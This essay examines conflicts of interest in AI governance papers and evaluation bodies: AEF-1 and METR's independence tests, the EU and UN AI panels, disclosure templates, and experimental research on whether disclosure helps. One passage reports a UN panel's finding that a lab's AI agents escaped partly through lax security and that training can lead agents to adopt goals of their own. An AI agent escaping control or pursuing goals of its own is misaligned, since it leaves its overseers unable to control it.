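Organisations that evaluate AI models have written tests of independence that can also be applied to papers. METR, which tests advanced models, asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the work less if they knew everything about how it was produced. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, instead runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist of specific questions, such as whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

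Suppose a professor signs a paper on AI licensing in March, while considering a job offer from a lab, and starts work there in June. The professor can truthfully answer "no" to AEF-1's employment question. The offer matters under METR's test, because most outsiders would want to know about it. But that test relies on authors to imagine what a stranger would think of them, and people tend to judge their own motives kindly. Two readers using a checklist will get the same answer, but only to the questions someone thought to include.

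Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, argues that AEF-1 leaves out too many questions. Its employment question doesn't cover pending offers or recently ended jobs and consulting contracts, although journals routinely ask about past years. In METR's assessment of Anthropic that November, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was still "no". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the assessment's own disclosure section. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but another evaluator could have filled in the same checklist without doing so.

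Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters for papers too, because several foundations and donors that support governance institutes have also invested in labs, and an author at such an institute may not know what its donors own. An organisation can partly address this problem by itself. For example, Transluce, which follows AEF-1, publishes the share of its revenue that comes from lab employees.

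The criticism is weaker where it concerns competitors. AEF-1 bars a company from controlling the evaluator that assesses it but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

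AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A defender could argue that this covers job offers and donors' shares. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question on the checklist would catch them. The objection still has merit, since people forget to disclose things when no question prompts them. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly by 5 December. People involved in the project had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after an earlier post about the evaluators' funders.

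*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls the AEF-1 standard one example and says that far more work is necessary. It asks for evaluators that no lab owns or governs, that have no other significant business with labs, and that keep full editorial control. Brundage and Anderljung, who led the two example papers, both signed. Lab employees helped write both papers, so neither could meet the condition on editorial control. Signing the letter wasn't hypocritical, because it is about evaluations and neither paper is one.

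The main change AEF-1 needs for policy papers is that its questions about "the system provider" should cover any organisation that the recommendations would help or harm. An evaluation concerns one company's system, but a recommendation on licensing affects many companies at once. The broader questions would also cover ties to rivals. For medical guidelines, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology already treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the document.

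A sensible order is to go through the checklist first, adding a look-back period of several years, and then ask METR's question about whatever is left. It helps if someone outside the author team answers that question.

### How official expert bodies handle interests

#### The EU's scientific panel

The EU panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act, and it can alert the Office to a serious risk from a particular model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for, or having a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term if that could affect their independence. According to its preamble, the Commission publishes members' declarations of interest so that people can trust the panel's work.

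The declaration form came with the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Applicants had to report, among other things:

- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the past five years;
- support in the past five years for their own research or for the research organisation they belong to;
- current shares worth more than €10,000 in one company, or carrying at least 5% of the votes;
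- posts in which they had defended an opinion on the panel's subject;
- relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

The form covers nonprofit and government bodies as well as companies, so a foundation grant to an applicant's institute counts if the foundation has an interest in AI. Members must also report changes, including "upcoming activities", which probably include a job someone has accepted but not started. Officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can refuse the appointment or keep the person out of particular meetings, drafting or votes.

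These rules would distinguish among the eight academics on *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which is more useful than giving them all one label. The rules would almost certainly have excluded Gillian Hadfield and Yonadav Shavit while their arrangements with OpenAI lasted. Anton Korinek and Robert Trager could have joined, but they would have had to declare their GovAI posts, even if unpaid.

The rules have gaps. A lab employee could resign one day and apply the next, leaving officials to judge how much the old job mattered. The form has space for the name, dates and a description of each source of research support but no column for the amount, so a $1,000 credit and a $1 million grant can look alike. The Commission also takes steps to keep the declarations out of search results, which protects members' privacy but means that someone who searches for an author's name may never find the best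 available record of that author's ties.

The Commission selects the panel's members, appoints its chair and assigns its tasks, so strict rules about companies don't also make the panel independent of the Commission. The panel can, however, issue alerts on its own initiative, by majority vote.

#### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel has more freedom from the body that set it up. The UN says its officials neither direct the panel's scientific work nor review its findings. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

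The panel's handling of money and members' interests is less clear. Tucker and colleagues point out that its first report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate cash from help in kind. The panel also hadn't published any member's declaration of interests when they wrote in July 2026. They add that none of this is evidence of capture. That is right, because the report would list a donor that paid for two meetings in the same way as one that paid most of the costs.

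Tucker and colleagues are open about their own position. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Two months later, on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported on an investigation by the British news outlet Byline Times in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Ahmed describes close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed, and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

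That acknowledgement matters because the panel's claim to independence rests largely on disclosure, but it doesn't show that the panel was biased. The kind of donor also matters, since someone who gave money to OpenAI when it was a charity got no shares in return, whereas an early investor in Anthropic may have gained a great deal. The panel also criticized OpenAI in its brief that week. It concluded that the company's agents had escaped partly because basic security had been neglected, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A tie to OpenAI's early donors doesn't obviously predict these conclusions, though some of those donors have long warned of the same danger.

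Kahl reports that the UN assessed nominees' declarations of interest before putting the nominees forward, and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. Outsiders can't see the results of these assessments, so they have to trust the UN's judgement of its own nominees.

The uncertainty exists partly because governments didn't settle who would write the panel's rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the founding resolution left this open because governments couldn't agree on more. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, all member states jointly decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

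Ties to governments are also a concern. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

#### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned, and had authority over its scope and choice of writers. In April 2025 the government announced that Mila, the institute he founded, would receive a contract worth £720,000, and it did not invite rival bids. Its reason was that Mila could employ researchers and writers who answered to him. According to Kahl, when a member of the House of Lords asked to see the conflict-of-interest assessment for the contract, a minister replied that the law requires the government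 only to confirm that it made one. So nobody outside government can tell which of Bengio's roles the assessment covered.

A similar question applies to the Alignment Project, the UK research fund that several labs support. Bengio sits on its advisory board, and the fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded and helps to lead. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants, and did not answer a question about which interests board members had declared.

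OpenAI is one of the fund's backers, so the grant gives Bengio at most a weak, indirect tie to a company that the UN panel later assessed. Given how critical the panel was, there is no sign that OpenAI benefited. The case shows why each body should ask about an expert's other official posts as well as company money. A fund, a contract office and a UN panel can each follow their own rules without anyone checking how an expert's roles affect one another.

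#### Who can see members' interests

| Body | Who can see them |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Anyone, on the Commission's website |
| World Health Organization | Disclosed ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN; nothing public as of July 2026 |

Tucker and colleagues, who compare the three older bodies, want the UN panel to publish declarations of interest and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. Publication lets outsiders check a declaration against the public record, as they can with the note printed in the *Science* version of "A Path". A confidential system can work just as well if the committee is diligent, but only committee members would know whether it was.

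### Whether strict rules would leave enough experts

The case against excluding everyone with industry ties is that most people who understand the most capable models have worked at or with labs. An academic who has never seen a large training run may recommend a test that doesn't work. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed letting each UN working group include up to three experts with industry ties. It also proposed an advisory council of AI companies and another for civil society. Trager, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, now directs the Oxford initiative.

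*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) to the European Commission, argues that AI companies have invested so heavily in universities that the Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest on the EU panel and should avoid them altogether. ICCL expects no shortage of candidates, because European governments already fund excellent academics. If there is a shortage, it suggests that experts with conflicts could sit on a separate advisory forum.

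In its letter, ICCL quotes a US antitrust official's remark that truly neutral academic experts are becoming rare in many fields, but then assures the Commission that it won't find it difficult to set up an excellent and impartial panel. Both could be true if neutral experts are rare in the United States and common in Europe, but the letter gives no figures for either region.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a tie. A ban on anyone who had ever had a link to a large technology company would exclude most professors like those in Abdalla and Abdalla's study. A ban on current jobs and contracts is much milder, and the Commission showed it is workable by filling all 60 seats under such a rule. Those 60 members may still have past or indirect ties, which anyone can now check in their declarations.

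The UN had even more choice, with over 2,600 applicants for 40 seats. If only one in 20 were both well qualified and free of lab ties, that would still leave 130 candidates. A shortage is more likely in narrow specialities, such as the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where a panel might find only two suitable people, both of whom might have worked for a lab.

In those cases, a body can use what insiders know without giving them a vote. The heart associations let a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. The EU panel can hold hearings with companies and must publish the conclusions. For a governance paper, researchers could interview lab staff and name them as sources, while people without lab ties write the recommendations. However, lab employees may be less candid in an interview than as coauthors,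 and less willing to defend the result inside their company.

The strictness of conflict-of-interest rules should depend on the experts' powers. An alert from the EU panel could lead to action against a company, and ICCL warned that companies would win in court if the panel was not impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the study panels of a network of science academies, states that allegations of conflict can undermine a report even if its authors are competent.

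A governance paper has no legal force, and officials can read it alongside papers with opposing conclusions. It can be useful without being independent, as long as a government that cites it names the labs whose staff helped write it and doesn't describe it as independent.

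## Writing a disclosure that policymakers can use

A government can name the labs tied to a paper only if the authors have disclosed them. Many governance papers appear in places that don't ask about such ties, so authors need a disclosure procedure they can follow without a journal's form.

### What to list

Each author should make an entry for every organisation with a stake in the recommendations that employed, paid or supported them in the five years before submission. The entry should give:

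- the organisation's name, and what it sells or campaigns for;
- the kind of tie, including unpaid roles and free access to models;
- the start and end dates, including a job the author has accepted but not started;
- the amount, in a band, and whether it went to the author or to an institution;
- which recommendations would help or harm the organisation.

Four bands are enough for disclosing dollar amounts: under $5,000, $5,000 to $50,000, $50,000 to $250,000, and over $250,000. Bands protect some privacy, and officials don't need to know a professor's exact fee. An author whose spouse works at a lab can write "a member of my household" instead of giving a name.

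Authors usually leave out the last item, although they know the proposals better than anyone. "Unclear" is an acceptable answer for a proposal like licensing, where people disagree about who would gain.

The disclosure should include a separate entry for the paper itself, because a company can influence a text without paying any of the academics. It should state who convened the work, who paid for workshops and staff time, who could review or block the text, and what the funders stand to gain or lose. If a company asked for changes, the authors should list which of them they made.

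It is easiest to start a shared file at the first meeting and have each author update and approve their own entry before submission.

### One paper, two statements

Suppose three authors write a paper called *Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. It recommends that (1) AI labs report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours, (2) outside testers examine every large model before release, and (3) the government pay for computing power for university testers. The people and organisations are invented. The usual kind of statement would read:

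> Ruth Adeyemi works for Halden AI. Karl Lindqvist and Joan Pereira have received support from industry and philanthropic sources. We thank the participants in a May 2026 workshop. All views are our own.

A full statement would read:

> This statement covers the five years to 1 October 2026, when we submitted the paper. Ruth Adeyemi has worked on policy at Halden AI, which trains large models, since March 2023. She earns more than $250,000 a year and owns Halden shares worth more than $250,000. Recommendations 1 and 2 would cost Halden money, but recommendation 2 would cost its smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. Karl Lindqvist is a professor of computer science at Westbrook University. Halden paid him $5,000 to $50,000 for testing a model between February and August 2024, under a contract that still prevents him from discussing the results. Since January 2025 Halden has given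 his group credits worth under $5,000 and access to an unreleased model, which a doctoral student needs for her thesis. Since 2025 he has also owned a quarter of Plumbline, a start-up that tests AI models, whose shares have no market price. Recommendation 2 would bring Plumbline customers, so he did not help draft or approve it. Recommendation 3 could benefit his department. Joan Pereira has been a research fellow at Westbrook's Centre for Technology Policy since 2022. The Tarn Foundation has given the centre more than $250,000 a year since 2024, about 60% of its budget. Tarn aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and owns shares in Brightwater AI, a rival of Halden. Recommendations 1 and 2 would cost Brightwater money. Pereira has no direct ties to an AI lab. Halden and the centre jointly held the May 2026 workshop. Halden wrote the agenda and paid the costs ($50,000 to $250,000), and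 the centre chose the guests. Our employers paid for our time. Halden's lawyers read the draft in August and could have refused Adeyemi permission to sign. At their request, we removed an unpublished incident and lengthened the deadline in recommendation 1 from 24 hours to 72. The Tarn Foundation did not see the draft.

An official who reads the short version learns only that one author works for a lab and that the other two have had money from somewhere. An official who reads the full version also learns that the 72-hour deadline came from a lab's lawyers, and can ask engineers elsewhere whether 24 hours would be practical. The full version also discloses that the coauthor who knows most about testing recused himself from the recommendation on testing. His recusal is reassuring about his motives, but it gives the official a reason to check with another tester that the proposal would work.

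Some of the extra information counts in the authors' favour. Adeyemi signed two recommendations that would cost her employer money, and Pereira's funder had no chance to edit the text.

Lindqvist's entry is also one way to handle a confidential contract. If a contract forbids naming the client, the author can describe the type of company. If it forbids even that, the author should leave the affected recommendations to someone else.

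Real statements usually fall between these two versions. NBER, a US economics research organisation, publishes disclosures by four economists who study AI. Ajay Agrawal reports shares in "a number of technology companies" without naming them. Avi Goldfarb begins by declaring no direct conflicts of interest, but then gives the year of the latest grant from each funder, including Google in 2009, and names consulting clients such as Meta. None of the four economists gives amounts.

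Catherine Tucker, another of the four, keeps a full list on a university web page and links to it. This reduces paperwork, since an author with many ties can update one page and explain in each new paper only how those ties are relevant. But the list was dated October 2022 when NBER copied it in April 2025. Authors who use a standing page should check its date at submission and save a copy with the paper, so that later readers see the version that was current at submission.

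### When disclosure makes advice worse

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which reports that people advising others on the value of coins in a jar gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full design and results.

The 147 participants were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. "Estimators" saw each of six jars for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these groups the estimator saw a note disclosing this incentive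 in large type under the suggestion. The jars held an average of $18.16.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
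| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. Their individual errors grew, although high and low guesses cancelled out to give an average of $18.14, which was almost exactly right. Estimators also earned less, but the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

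Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in a follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

The coin experiment was flawed because most people undervalued the jars. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and ignoring it could make a guess worse. So Cain and colleagues ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 when it was undisclosed and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly, which made them more accurate, but disclosure still affected earnings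 in much the same way.

People who write governance papers have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous students. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin experiment in which advisers also had reputations to protect. They still warn that compulsory disclosure can make things worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Some experiments find that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

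Unlike the students, an official can get a second opinion. Someone who knows that a lab asked for a 72-hour deadline can consult people outside the lab, whereas an estimator could only guess how far to adjust. Disclosure is useful mainly because it helps officials decide where else to seek advice.

Detailed warnings may do little by themselves. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the person who supplied the figure wanted a high answer, some that the person wanted a low one, and some only that the person might want to influence them. None of these warnings significantly reduced the figure's effect on the students' answers. An official would do better to get an estimate from another source before reading a paper's proposed number.

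### How much readers discount a conflicted paper

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of the US public. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, such as the effect of access to abortion on women's earnings, and rated how much they believed each one. They then read a randomly chosen disclosure and reported how it changed their trust. On average, a conflict of interest reduced trust by 28%.

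| What the disclosure revealed | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received $1 million | −44% |
| A private organisation supplied the data | −20% |
| The supplier had a right to review the paper | −52% |
| The supplier had waived that right | +12% |
| The author's politics matched the result | −17% |

Making the payment a hundred times larger reduced trust by only another seven percentage points, so broad bands are good enough for disclosing amounts. Control over the text had a much larger effect, so mentioning the lawyers' review matters more than working out the exact value of credits.

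The survey measured what readers believe, and they may be wrong about how much bias a tie causes. Respondents were also asked about research findings that they were told came from highly reputable journals, so the percentages may not apply to policy advice.

#### The penalty for candour

Barrios and colleagues estimate that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less to readers than the same paper without one. This is more than the 28% drop in trust because readers already suspect some conflicts before anyone discloses them.

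A short calculation reproduces the figures. If a paper known to have no conflict is worth 100, one with a known conflict is worth 61. Readers who expect 39% of papers to have conflicts, the rate Barrios and colleagues found in the *American Economic Review*, will value a paper whose conflict status they don't know at 0.61 × 100 + 0.39 × 61, or about 85. Disclosing a conflict lowers that value by 28%, to 61.

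So an author with a tie loses 24 points by disclosing it, while one who doesn't disclose keeps 85. Authors with no ties also lose, because readers give them 85 points instead of 100. Only 2% of the economists surveyed thought academic economists disclosed their conflicts properly.

The remedy is to require every author to file a statement, even those with nothing to report, and to check a sample of the statements against public records. Authors with ties would then no longer be better off staying silent, and readers could believe a statement of "none". Authors who disclose a tie can also recover some trust by getting the funder to waive its right of review and saying so.

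The 39% discount is uncertain. Critics writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, accept its logic but question its assumptions, and they point out that it depends heavily on how often readers expect conflicts. If readers expected conflicts in 60% of papers, the same 28% fall in trust would imply a discount of 49%.

According to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, Barrios and colleagues want papers with conflicts of interest to be given less weight in literature reviews, promotions and legal cases. In a ProMarket interview, the competition lawyer Magali Eben objects that nobody has a reliable way to measure how large the reduction should be. An official has even less reason to apply a fixed reduction to a whole paper, since one of its recommendations can help a funder while another harms it.

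### The philosophers' open letter

Philosophers have recently argued about most of these issues. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) explain why they wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of conflicts of interest (COI). They say technology companies now sponsor a lot of research in AI ethics, while philosophy has almost no norms for reporting that sponsorship. About 170 people had signed the letter when the article appeared in July.

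Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) quotes a list of what authors would have to report, including jobs, paid and unpaid consulting, grants, investments, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. The letter also calls for disclosures on past papers. Some journals would have little to change. Philosophy of Science's *Publishing ethics*, for example, already requires a declaration from every author.

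Victor Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, accepts the main proposal but thinks it goes too far on personal relationships. Kumar also thinks that adding disclosures to past papers would apply a rule that did not exist when authors submitted them. Kumar is right about friendships, which are hard to define and involve people who never agreed to appear in a journal. Shared finances are easier to define, so a rule could extend only to the author's household. A dated note on a past paper would be fair if officials still rely on the paper and the note does not imply that the author broke a rule.

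Kumar's larger worry is guilt by association. The letter's final paragraph suggests that journals may want to do more than require disclosure, and Kumar fears bans or informal punishment for philosophers with industry funding. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked the letter writers about the same thing. Callender replied that they wanted only transparency, but personally supports cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco.

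That reply won't bind a future editor, so journals should write the promise into their disclosure rules. The Academic Society for Competition Law offers a model. Giorgio Monti, who chaired the committee that updated its policy, told ProMarket that members who disclose outside funding can still speak at its events and submit their papers anywhere.

Kumar also argues that AI ethics already leans heavily against the industry, because journals and grant-makers reward philosophers for finding problems, and that a few funded enthusiasts make the field more balanced. Callender answers that a handful of industry-backed scientists had a large effect on the public debates over tobacco and climate change. Neither argument settles whether readers should know about an individual author's grant. Kumar thinks they should, and wants the same rule for foundation funding, which would cover the Templeton Foundation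 grant acknowledged in Kumar's own essay.

Patrick Lin signed the letter but raised the most practical objection, the burden of disclosure. Lin doubted that anyone could work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips, and feared that others might misuse a public list. O'Connor thought the effort was no reason to hide possible industry influence. Callender recalled the luxury trips that drug companies once gave doctors. A sensible limit would be to list only trips from the past five years that an organisation with a stake in the paper paid for.

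### What to add to disclosure

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology require the chair and at least half of a guideline's writing committee to have no relevant industry ties. For the other members, recusal covers drafting as well as voting, and the guideline lists the sections each member withdrew from.

Lindqvist did the same in the invented paper, but recusal doesn't always work. If every academic coauthor of the 2020 report had withdrawn from the recommendation on university computing, only authors without a university post would have been left to write it. The authors then need an outsider, such as a public auditor.

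The heart associations' rule for chairs would also suit governance papers, since lead authors usually decide what to cut and which objections to accept. Who it would exclude depends on which ties count. Markus Anderljung, who led *Frontier AI Regulation* while at GovAI, would have been eligible if only lab jobs counted, but not if foundation funding for an author's institute also counted.

Limits on the share of a budget that one funder may supply are hard to introduce. Suppose Pereira's centre has a budget of $1 million, including $600,000 from the Tarn Foundation, and decides that no funder may supply more than 25%. To keep all of Tarn's money, the centre would have to raise another $1.4 million elsewhere, bringing its budget to $2.4 million. Few institutes could do that quickly, so a limit should be phased in over several years, or the centre will have to dismiss staff.

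Pooling money is another way to weaken the link between a donor and a result. Tucker and colleagues recommend it for the UN's AI panel, so that no government's contribution pays for a particular piece of work. A pool helps less if all the donors want the same thing, as they might if only labs contributed.

Funders can also agree in advance not to influence the text. Monti's think tank gives sponsors its independence policy before they sign up, and Monti says Dutch research rules require academics to publish even when a funder dislikes the findings. A lab is unlikely to give up all control over what its employees sign, but it could limit its review to trade secrets and security, and let the academics publish without its employees as co-authors if the two sides disagree.

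Public computing power would reduce academics' need for lab credits. Eben sees researchers' dependence on companies for data as the underlying problem, and the same applies to models. But public hardware can run only the models that researchers can obtain. Lindqvist's student would still need Halden's permission to study an unreleased model unless a law gave approved researchers access.
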